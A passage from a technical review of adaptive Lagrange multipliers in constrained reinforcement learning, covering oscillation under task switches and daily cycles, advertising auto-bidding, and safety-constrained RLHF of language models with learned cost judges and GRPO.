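The researchers used training tasks to set each cap. They tried a series of fixed multipliers and chose the largest one before the agent's return fell to 75% or less of what it earned with no multiplier. On those tasks, the average λ peaked early, at 0.25 to 0.46 of the cap, and then declined slowly. The average covers many runs with different budgets, so λ may have gone much higher in some runs and stayed at zero in others.

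The table shows the share of episodes that went over budget on new tasks. All three versions use the same trained network. DarkRoom is the grid world with hidden obstacles.

| Environment | Cap on λ | Fixed λ | Over budget, no multiplier | Over budget, fixed λ | Over budget, adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1 | 0.3 | 20.9% | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| PointGoal | 30 | 1 | 13.9% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
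| CarGoal | 10 | 0.3 | 20.1% | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 0.3 | 18.2% | 18.0% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 30 | 10 | 21.0% | 17.4% | 18.4% |

The adaptive multiplier had fewer violations than the fixed one in three environments, the same number in PointGoal and slightly more in Ant. The differences are small, and part of the advantage may come from a stronger penalty. In HalfCheetah, the fixed value was only 3% of the cap, so the test there is close to a comparison with no multiplier. The PointGoal result is weak evidence either way, because the agent reached its goal in only about one episode in six.

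Even with the adaptive multiplier, 14% to 18% of episodes went over budget. Updating λ quickly is therefore not enough to prevent most violations when the agent doesn't know where the hazards are and can predict only immediate costs.

Starting at zero also discards what the agent learned about λ on earlier visits. For a recurring task, the agent could load a stored λ and keep adjusting it after each episode. Because the weights never change, the stored value would not become outdated as it does when a network keeps training. The researchers didn't test this, and they cleared both λ and the agent's history between tasks. If the task changed without a clear boundary, the agent would still be choosing actions based on its history of the old task when λ began to change.

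## Environments that keep changing

Storing a multiplier for each task works when an agent moves between a few distinct tasks. An advertising system that bids for ad space around the clock has no clear boundaries between tasks. The number of visitors, the rival bids and the chance that a visitor buys all shift between night and evening. Baelde, whose formulas describe the oscillations in the two-variable model, had such a system in mind when he wrote his paper. The agent must spend a set budget over the day, and the multiplier λ acts as the price of that budget.

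*Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. A PID controller adjusts each campaign's bids by comparing results with a target, such as a spending curve for the day. No single set of gains suits every campaign and traffic pattern, so a learned model chooses new proportional and integral gains for each campaign every morning. In a live test, this lowered the cost per click by 0.25% without reducing revenue. The gains then stay fixed for 24 hours, so they can't adapt to changes within the day.

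Some earlier theory covers constrained problems that change over time. Ding and Lavaei, in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, assume that the total change stays below a known bound. A daily cycle adds the same amount of change every day, so the total keeps growing. Baelde instead asks whether the multiplier λ follows the cycle or starts to oscillate around it.

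### When the limit rises and falls

In task A of the two-variable model, the robot's optimal multiplier is 1 minus its cost limit. If the limit cycles smoothly between 0.2 and 0.4, the optimal multiplier moves between 0.8 and 0.6. When the cycle is slow, λ follows the optimal multiplier and so swings by 0.2, whatever the step sizes are. In general, the swing is 2Aa/c², where A is how far the limit moves to either side of its average.

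Slowing the multiplier down makes it average over the cycle only if the cycle is short compared with the multiplier's response time. With α = 0.01 and η = 0.05, Baelde found that λ swung by 0.2 for a cycle of about 63,000 steps and by 0.02 for one of 63 steps. But a nearly constant λ also keeps the robot's speed nearly constant, so the robot exceeds its changing limit for about half of each cycle. This might be acceptable for an advertiser who cares only about the day's total, but not for a robot that must respect a lower limit during busy hours.

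A fast multiplier can instead swing too far. The policy and multiplier naturally oscillate together, with a period of about 628 steps when η = 0.001 and α = 0.1. If the limit oscillates with the same period, it amplifies their swings. At the worst period, λ swings by roughly rc²/a² times the unavoidable amount, where r is the step-size ratio α/η. For a limit that moves by 0.1 either way, Baelde calculated worst-case swings of 0.29 at r = 1, 2.1 at r = 10 and 22.3 at r = 100.

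In practice, λ can't swing by 22, because it would hit zero first. But the response is proportional to how far the limit moves, so even much smaller movements can matter. At r = 100, a limit that moves by 0.001 either way would make λ swing by 0.22. On each swing, the cost would rise 0.011 above the limit, eleven times as far as the limit moved.

### When the same behaviour costs more at some hours

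The daily cycle can also change how strongly behaviour affects cost. The same bid buys far more ad views at 9 p.m. than at 3 a.m. Baelde considers this the more realistic kind of change in advertising. In the model, c (the change in cost per unit of θ) rises and falls with the cycle.

The two updates use different sources of information about c. The policy update depends on how the cost would change if the agent behaved differently, so it uses a prediction from a learned network called a cost critic. The multiplier update needs only the size of the violation, so it uses the measured cost. OmniSafe's code, for example, uses a learned cost advantage for the policy and the average measured episode cost for λ. A critic trained on several days of data may predict nearly the same cost at every hour, while the measured cost follows the cycle.

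A child on a swing goes higher by standing up and squatting at the right moments, twice per swing. A mismatch between the predicted and measured effects can build up an oscillation in a similar way. Baelde shows this with a quantity that acts as the energy of the oscillation:

E = αx² + ηy²,

where x is again the excess cost (with c = 1) and y is the error in λ. Writing c_m for the measured effect of behaviour on cost and c_e for the critic's estimate, the energy changes at the rate

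E′ = −2ηαa x² + 2ηα(c_m − c_e)xy.

The first term always drains energy. The second is zero when the estimate and the measurement agree, but it can add energy whenever (c_m − c_e) and xy have the same sign. Because x and y oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, xy rises and falls twice per cycle. A mismatch that also rises and falls twice per cycle can therefore add energy in every cycle.

The oscillation grows if the mismatch adds energy faster than the first term removes it. Let h be the depth of the mismatch as a fraction of c. For example, if the measured effect varies by 30% either way and the estimate varies by 10% in step with it, h is 0.2. Averaged over a swing in which x reaches X, the loss is ηαaX² and the gain is at most ηαchX²√r/2. The gain is larger when

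h > 2a/(c√r) = 4ζ.

A less damped loop therefore tolerates less mismatch. With η = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.18 after accounting for the damping lost through simultaneous updates. In a numerical check, the estimate was constant and the measured effect varied by 20%. The oscillation grew by 0.00497% per step, close to the formula's prediction of 0.00494%, and so doubled about every 14,000 steps. When the effect varied by 15%, the oscillation died out.

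When the estimate and the measurement follow the same cycle, the second term vanishes and this kind of growth is impossible, however strong the cycle is. For updates in discrete steps, the step sizes must also be small enough. A low step-size ratio also protects against this growth. In the numerical tests with a and c equal to 1, no mismatch the model allows could start it at ratios up to 0.85.

A critic that follows the cycle can still cause trouble because it lags behind. Baelde gives a formula for the mismatch when a critic closes a fixed fraction of its error per unit of time. For a daily cycle, the formula gives a mismatch with about a quarter of the cycle's amplitude when the critic's time constant is one hour, and 72% when it is four hours.

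### How exposed existing systems are

The default ratios mentioned earlier come from three public codebases. OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents uses a multiplier step size of 0.05 and a policy step size of 0.0003, a ratio of 167. OmniSafe and SafePO both use 0.035 and 0.0003, a ratio of 117. If a and c are equal, a mismatch of about 15% would be enough to start the growth at the first ratio, and about 18% at the second. With OmniSafe's step sizes, the most dangerous cycle is about 970 updates long, so a system that updates every 90 seconds would resonate with a cycle of about one day.

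These figures probably overstate the danger to ordinary users of the three codebases. The ratios are upper bounds, and SafePO updates λ with Adam, so its 0.035 isn't equivalent to α in the formula. The defaults are also for versions of PPO, which collects new data for every update. PPO's cost advantage combines the costs in the latest batch with the critic's predictions, so it should follow a slow cycle fairly closely. An algorithm such as SAC, which trains its critic on a large store of past experience, is more likely to have a large mismatch.

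Many advertising systems may not have this problem. Baelde notes that the usual budget-pacing algorithms adjust the price of budget directly from measured spending. They have no separate cost estimate, so no mismatch can arise. His warning applies to bidding agents that learn a cost model.

Irregular traffic also helps. When he spread the mismatch over a range of frequencies 32 times as wide as the loop's damping rate, the threshold rose from 0.13 to 0.43. (These are root-mean-square depths, which for a regular wave are about 71% of the peak.)

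### A learning agent that locks into the cycle

Baelde tested the theory on a SAC agent, using task A again but with the cost of a given speed now varying by 40% either way. Each episode lasts one step. The critic learns from the latest 5,000 actions, which cover at least 14 cycles, so it learns the average cost. The step-size ratio is 100.

He tried five cycle lengths between 175 and 349 steps and trained three versions of the agent for 20,000 steps per run. The first has a plain multiplier, and the second adds a proportional term with a gain of 1. The third gives the critic the current point in the cycle, so that the policy update follows the same changes in cost as the multiplier update.

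A run counts as locked if λ develops a strong oscillation at half the frequency of the cycle. In an advertising system with a daily cycle, λ would take two days to complete each oscillation, and an engineer might notice high and low spending on alternate days. The table gives the locked runs for all five cycle lengths, and the other results only for the 242-step cycle, which is closest to the predicted resonance.

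| Version | Locked runs | Return | Average cost (limit 0.3) | Steps with λ at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplier | 29 of 50 | 0.227 | 0.278 | 25% |
| With proportional term | 2 of 50 | 0.232 | 0.282 | 23% |
| Critic knows the cycle | 0 of 25 | 0.238 | 0.293 | 11% |

Without a cycle, the plain agent's return was 0.248, so the cycle reduced its return by about 8%. Giving the critic information about the cycle recovered roughly half of that loss. At the longest and shortest cycles, however, the agent with the proportional term had a slightly higher return than the agent with this critic.

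Starting λ at the correct value did not prevent locking. In a related test with a ratio of about 58, he held λ at its optimal value for the first 5,000 steps. Out of ten runs, 2, 4 and 8 locked at cost variations of 15%, 20% and 30%, compared with 1, 4 and 10 without the hold. A warm start removes the initial error in λ, but the cycle keeps adding energy.

Lowering the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's from 100 to 10 helped. With the policy's step size about three times as large and the multiplier's about a third as large, none of ten runs locked at the 242-step cycle, whereas all ten had locked before. The change also slowed the response to a genuine task switch.

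#### Why the average cost looks safe

The average cost stayed below the limit in every version, which follows almost automatically from dual ascent. Over a long run in which λ stays bounded, its increases and decreases have to balance. Without the floor at zero, violations and periods under the limit would cancel exactly. The floor blocks some decreases, so the agent must spend more time under the limit to balance the increases.

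The average can therefore hide bursts of violation, as in the two-variable model. Baelde does not report the total over-limit cost, so the experiment shows how much the oscillation lowers return but not how much violation it causes. The low average is itself a loss for an advertiser, because 0.278 against a limit of 0.3 leaves about 7% of the budget unspent.

#### The failed prediction about PID

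Before the runs, Baelde predicted that the agent with the proportional term would still lock at the 242-step cycle. The extra damping raised the agent's predicted threshold from 0.15 to 0.30, but the cost varied by 0.40. He expected at least six of ten runs to lock, and none did.

He traces the error to λ's floor at zero. When the cost of a given speed rises and falls, the measured violation does too, even if the agent's speed stays constant. This pushes λ up and down directly, in addition to the slower growth caused by the mismatch. The direct swing would have carried λ 0.77 to either side of its optimal value of 0.70, so λ hit zero in every cycle. Holding λ at zero interrupts the regular timing that the slower oscillation depends on.

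The explanation seems right but incomplete. In a follow-up with variations of 30% and 35%, the original theory predicted that 16 of 20 runs would lock, and a simulation that included the floor predicted 9, but only 2 did. For the plain multiplier, the floor had the opposite effect and helped runs lock at cycle lengths where the theory predicted none would. The theory thus gives good predictions of when a small oscillation starts to grow, but poor ones of what happens once λ reaches zero.

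The floor also weakens the case for matching the two updates. In the two-variable model with a variation of 30%, λ swung by 2.69 with the mismatch and 2.78 without it, because the direct push alone drove λ to zero. The policy's average squared error was 14% larger with the mismatch. At a variation of 90%, the error was more than twice as large with the mismatch, but at a step-size ratio of 10, the version with the mismatch did better.

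### Using the same cost estimate for both updates

Baelde's main recommendation is to base both updates on the same cost estimate. The simplest way is to update λ from the critic's prediction instead of the measured cost. Any error in the critic then becomes an error in the constraint. If the critic's prediction is 0.02 too low, the agent settles 0.02 above its limit. An engineer can correct a steady error by comparing the prediction with the measured cost and adjusting the limit.

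This version of the remedy could be dangerous after an abrupt switch. When the warehouse floor becomes slippery, the robot's bumps rise from 25 to 100, but a critic trained on the dry floor still predicts 25. If λ depends on that prediction, it won't rise until the critic has learned about the new floor. Giving the critic the time of day, much as in the SAC experiment, avoids this problem because λ still responds to measured cost, but it works only for changes the engineer can describe in advance.

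An engineer might instead vary the multiplier's step size to cancel the known traffic cycle, but this removes the cycle only from the multiplier update. If the critic already follows the cycle, the adjustment creates the mismatch that causes the growth, so the policy's step size has to vary in the same way.

### From smooth cycles to abrupt switches

Baelde doesn't test abrupt task switches, so the rest of this comparison is inference from the two-variable model. A single switch, such as the one from task A to task B, starts an oscillation that dies out. Regular switching can keep the oscillation going, and the interval between switches then matters more than the difference between the tasks.

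Suppose the robot alternates between two tasks whose optimal multipliers are 0.7 and 0.8, with η = 0.001, α = 0.1 and λ carried over at each switch. If each oscillation dies out before the next switch, the cost never rises more than 0.0093 above the limit. If the task changes every 315 steps, which is half the oscillation's natural period, each switch comes when λ is furthest from the new task's optimum. The bursts then grow over about 15 switches to 0.064, nearly seven times as high. If the task changes every 629 steps, the oscillations from successive switches partly cancel, and the bursts settle at 0.0054.

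If the tasks differ more, the bursts stop growing early because λ cannot fall below zero. When the robot alternates between tasks A and B every 315 steps, the first burst in task B peaks at 0.093 over the limit and the later ones at 0.158. The later bursts are as high as the burst after a reset because λ has fallen to zero by the time each later visit to task B begins.

In both examples, the reward changes but the cost of a given speed doesn't, so the growth doesn't depend on a mismatch. Loading a stored multiplier at each switch would prevent the growth. Alternating between a dry and a slippery floor is closer to the case that Baelde analyses. A critic trained on a mixture of both floors would predict the same average cost for each, while the measured cost would jump at every switch. In the model, the most dangerous interval between switches would then be about 157 steps, because the full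 cycle has to be half as long as the natural swing.

Abrupt alternation should also need slightly less mismatch than a smooth cycle. A square wave contains a sine wave of the same period whose amplitude is about 27% larger than the square wave's, which would lower the threshold from 0.18 to about 0.14. But real task switches rarely come at such regular intervals, and irregular timing would weaken the effect, as irregular traffic does.

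### An unresolved disagreement

Baelde's formulas are exact only under the restrictive conditions noted for the two-variable model. His SAC agent also updates its policy with plain gradient steps, whereas most practical agents use Adam, which keeps changing the effective step size. Under further conditions, the theory covers several limits that follow the same cycle, but he leaves open what happens when the limits follow different cycles.

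One published result appears to contradict the theory. Stooke and colleagues found that oscillations in Safety Gym shrank and disappeared as they raised the integral gain, which plays the role of α. According to Baelde, a larger α should leave the loop less damped and make the worst case worse. He suggests that the frequency of the disturbances in Safety Gym depends on how fast the policy improves, and that raising α increases the loop's natural frequency until the two no longer match. If so, the oscillations should first grow and then shrink as the gain rises, but he has not tested this.

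A simpler explanation comes from the two-variable model, in which a larger α lowers the bursts that follow a single change in the optimal multiplier. Safety Gym imposes no regular cycle, so its oscillations may be responses to separate events, such as the agent learning a new skill. If so, they should shrink steadily as the gain rises, without growing first. Repeating the 2020 experiment with more closely spaced low gains could distinguish between the two explanations.

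## Language models trained in rounds with a learned safety penalty

Developers often train language models in rounds. Between rounds they may collect new prompts, retrain the models that score the answers and change the safety limit, so a new round resembles an abrupt task switch. In an early example that used a Lagrange multiplier, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained the Beaver series of chat models in three rounds (*Safe RLHF*).

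### A reward model and a cost model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then trains to earn a high predicted reward. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer safe or harmful using 14 categories of harm.

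The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learned from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so its output is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but they considered this hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead. They could make the limit stricter by setting it below zero. As with the robot's bumps, an average limit still allows some very harmful answers if the others are safe enough.

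The language model trains with PPO on the reward minus λ times the cost, all divided by 1 + λ, as in the PID method of Stooke and colleagues. After each step, λ is updated using a moving average of recent costs.

### Updating the logarithm of λ

Safe RLHF doesn't use the standard dual ascent formula. It updates the logarithm of λ:

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × (average cost − limit).

Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ above zero without a floor, but it also makes the update speed depend on λ. For small steps, λ changes by about αλ² times the excess cost, whereas dual ascent changes it by α times the excess. The two rules are equally fast at λ = 1, but the logarithmic rule is a hundred times slower at λ = 0.1 and 36 times faster at λ = 6.

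The table gives the approximate number of updates needed to raise λ to 1 when α is 0.04 and the cost stays 1 above the limit.

| Starting λ | Dual ascent | Logarithmic update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 225 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 2,500 |

Each update lowers 1/λ by roughly α times the excess over the limit, so raising λ requires a total excess of at least (1/starting λ − 1/final λ)/α. This total grows without bound as the starting λ approaches zero.

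A long safe period then slows the response to a later violation. Suppose λ starts at 1 and the cost stays 1 below the limit for 500 updates. λ falls to about 0.05, and if the cost then moves to 1 above the limit, λ needs about 500 more updates to return to 1. Under dual ascent, λ would have stopped at zero after 25 updates and needed only 25 to come back. The logarithmic rule has no such floor, so the longer the model stays safe, the longer λ takes to recover when the model becomes unsafe.

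### Three rounds with hand-set multipliers

The first round started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that follows instructions, and each later round started from the previous Beaver model. Prompts for the first round came mainly from public safety datasets. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added prompts that had made it give harmful answers. They also collected new human judgements and trained new reward and cost models.

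| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resulting model | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Safety prompts not yet solved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Prompts from attacks on the model | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Cost model's accuracy at separating safe from harmful | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

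Dai and colleagues set λ to a round number at the start of each round, so they evidently did not carry its value over from the previous round. They don't explain their choice of starting values for λ or report its final values.

They plotted λ and the smoothed cost for the first round only, which lasted about 300 steps. The axis for λ runs up to 6, so λ probably rose well above 1 while the model broke the limit. That would have taken a net violation of at least 83 units, such as 42 updates with an average cost of 2. λ fell once the model met the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the same rise and fall within 20 training steps, starting from a model already trained with a fixed λ of 2.

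Carrying λ over between rounds could have worked badly in Safe RLHF. If λ had reached 6 and the cost had then stayed 5 below the limit for 100 steps, λ would have dropped to about 0.2. Raising it from there to 1 in the second round would take at least 100 units of over-limit cost, compared with 25 from the hand-set value of 0.5. In the two-variable model, carrying λ over never caused more total violation than resetting it, but that model reset λ to zero.

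The new cost model is another reason the old λ may be wrong. If it assigned every answer twice the cost that the previous model did, the right λ would be half as large. The same limit of −3 could also require different behaviour in the third round than in the second.

On the evaluation prompts, human reviewers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The paper charts the rates for Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2 but doesn't give the numbers. Its cost model also classified fewer answers as harmful after the second round. The third round mainly made answers more helpful while keeping most of them harmless.

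These results are for finished models, so they don't show whether costs jumped at the start of a round. The rounds also differed in prompts, cost models, limits, step sizes and other training settings. Even with a full record of λ, we could not separate the effect of its starting value from the effects of these changes.

### Comparison with fixed penalties

Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare the answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than the adaptive multiplier. They tested no weight between 2 and 5, so a better fixed value may exist.

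*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps much of the same training procedure but replaces the multiplier with a fixed weight on the part of the cost above a threshold, so it has no dual lag. Because costs below the threshold carry no penalty, a large weight is also less likely to make the model needlessly cautious. The weight still has to be large enough for every later round, including rounds whose cost model uses a different scale.

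A more recent paper, *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026), recorded λ in enough detail to show why a fixed weight is hard to choose. Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads text and images, to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. One multiplier limited how often the model gave harmful help, and another limited how often it refused harmless requests. Training lasted 80 steps, and an independent language model judged the answers to about 1,000 attack prompts not used in training.

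| Limit on harmful help, or fixed weight | λ for harm at the end | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 12.2% |
| Limit of 20% | 0 | 12.0% |
| Limit of 10% | 1.42 | 7.6% |
| Limit of 5% | 3.78 | 6.5% |
| Fixed weight of 2 | 2 | 8.1% |
| Fixed weight of 1.42 | 1.42 | 12.0% |

Under the 10% limit, λ rose to 2 and then fell to about 1.4. Training from the beginning with a fixed weight of 2 worked about as well as adjusting λ during training, but a fixed weight of 1.42 was no better than having no limit. The final λ can therefore be too low for a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse. This matters if developers reuse the saved λ with the original model, but less if they continue from the trained one.

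The table shows results from one random seed per setting. Over three seeds, the 10% limit reduced harmful answers from 11.0% to 7.5% on average, although with one seed the rate barely changed.

### When the judge is wrong

A robot's software can count bumps directly, but a language model's cost usually comes from another model's judgement. Dual ascent compares the average judgement with the limit, so a judge that ranks answers well can still mislead it. Han proves that if λ settles between zero and its cap, then

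actual harm rate = limit − bias,

where the bias is the judge's average estimate minus the actual rate. With a limit of 10%, a judge that overestimates harm by 4 percentage points makes training aim for 6%.

Larger errors can prevent λ from settling. Han used a small open model as a judge, which overestimated refusals by 16 percentage points. Training therefore targeted an actual refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible. The multiplier on refusals rose to between 1.5 and 3.0 even though the language model refused only about 2% of harmless requests. The high multiplier pushed the language model to refuse less and weakened the effect of the limit on harm.

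Han corrected the judge by fitting its scores to labelled training answers, about 200 for each question the judge had to answer. The penalty and the multiplier update used the corrected scores, while the main reward still used the original ones. With the correction, harmful answers fell from 7.6% to 4.8% over three seeds, and the multiplier on refusals stayed near zero.

In another test, Han distorted the scores of a second judge, Jev, without changing how it ranked the answers. Inflated scores drove both multipliers to their cap of 10 in every seed. Deflated scores let the multiplier on harm fall back to zero, and 12.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 7.5% under undistorted scores.

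These results suggest that replacing the judge can by itself act like a task switch. If the old judge was accurate and the new one overestimates harm by 5 percentage points, a 10% limit becomes a 5% limit in practice. In Han's runs, λ ended at 1.42 under the 10% limit, but under the 5% limit it had reached 3.78 and was still rising. A fixed weight didn't transfer well between judges either. A weight of 2 gave 8.1% harmful answers with Jev and 9.7% with the open judge. The corrected adaptive method gave 7.1% with the open judge.

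The correction can also become outdated. The open judge's error on refusals stayed nearly constant during training, but its error on harm changed as the language model changed. Han therefore fitted the correction to answers from a whole training run rather than from the initial model alone. Developers who train in rounds would probably need to recheck the correction each round.

### When λ has no effect on the policy

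Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. This normalization replaces a separate network that predicts future reward, but it can also cancel the multiplier.

In Han's setup, an answer to a harmful prompt earns 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the estimated probability that it gives harmful help. Two answers with p equal to 0.1 and 0.3 earn 0.9 and 0.7 at λ = 0, and 0.5 and −0.5 at λ = 4. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, they score +1 and −1 in both cases, so raising λ does not change how the model learns from this prompt.

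Han observed this failure in training. The multiplier λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but 10.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 8.9% under GRPO without a limit. No starting value of λ could fix this. An engineer who saw only the rising λ might wrongly conclude that the penalty was getting stronger.

One remedy is to skip the division, as the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO does. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* uses Dr. GRPO to train agents with a multiplier for each budget.

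Another remedy is to normalise the reward and each cost separately, then apply the multipliers. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compared this with combining the reward and costs before normalising. They trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, rewarding short answers while setting minimum rates for correct answers, the right format and whole-number results.

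| Model size (parameters) | Correct, combined first | Correct, normalised separately | Correct, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on combined scores wrote answers less than half as long, which apparently made them less correct. Separate normalisation made the correctness constraint more effective, although PPO-Lagrangian did slightly better at this size.

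Girgis and colleagues also logged the multipliers while training a vision-language model to plan a car's route. With separate normalisation, the model learned to stay within the drivable area during about the first 1,000 steps. Around step 2,500, it got worse at avoiding collisions, and the multiplier on collisions rose sharply. The multipliers a model needs can therefore change during a single task. The team says its work focuses on environments with a fixed distribution, so it did not test a task switch.

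*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) uses a multiplier to keep customer-service agents' costs, such as compensation for customers, within a budget. It adds a proportional term because standard updates often oscillate and overshoot.

### Many tasks in one batch

A robot usually trains on one task at a time, but a batch for a language model can mix coding questions, medical advice and attempts to obtain dangerous information. Under a single λ, safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others. Suppose the limit is −3, as in the later Beaver rounds, and 90% of the prompts are ordinary, with answers that have an average cost of −4. The other 10% are attacks, with answers that have an average cost of +6. The batch average is −3, so λ doesn't change even though the model gives harmful answers to the attacks.

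If the next round doubles the share of attacks to 20%, the average rises to −2 and λ starts to rise, even though the model answers every kind of prompt exactly as before. The higher λ also applies to ordinary prompts and can make the model refuse some of them. Changing the mix of prompts can have the same effect as a task switch, and the batch average doesn't show which prompts caused it.

Separate multipliers reduce the problem when the training data label each prompt by type. Han calculates harm only on harmful prompts and refusals only on harmless ones, so adding harmless prompts doesn't lower the measured harm rate. But both multipliers affect the training of the same model, and the wrongly high multiplier on refusals interfered with the limit on harm. Han kept the same mix of prompt types throughout each run.

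### Violations during training need not reach users

Harmful text that a language model writes during training may reach only the software that scores it, whereas a robot's bumps happen on a real warehouse floor. Developers can also test the model before release. The Beaver team, for example, compared versions saved at different training steps and ran its full evaluation only on the promising ones. A temporary burst of harmful text may then waste only computing time, provided training continues long enough to correct it.

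Short training runs make this less certain. Under Han's 5% limit, the estimated harm rate was still 9% when training ended after 80 steps. The multiplier settled in a longer run of 120 steps. If developers stop training before λ has risen enough, the finished model keeps the behaviour the limit was meant to remove. A tool-using agent that sends real messages or spends real money during training can also do harm immediately, as a robot can.

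### Evidence from a changed environment

None of these language-model studies changes the task and then compares carrying λ over with resetting it. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) comes closer. It adds a new danger zone to a navigation task and measures violations before and after, but it reports no values of λ.

| Method | Violation rate before | Violation rate after |
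|---|---|---|
| Learned constraint | 0.833 | 1.523 |
| Constraint written by hand | 1.102 | 1.860 |
| No constraint | 1.757 | 2.588 |

The rate rose by 0.69 with the learned constraint and by 0.83 without it. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from the more dangerous environment rather than from an outdated penalty, though results varied widely across the ten trials. These agents did not use a language model. With the learned constraint, a version built on DistilBERT, a small language model, had no violations before or after the change, but it succeeded only 20% of the time in each environment.
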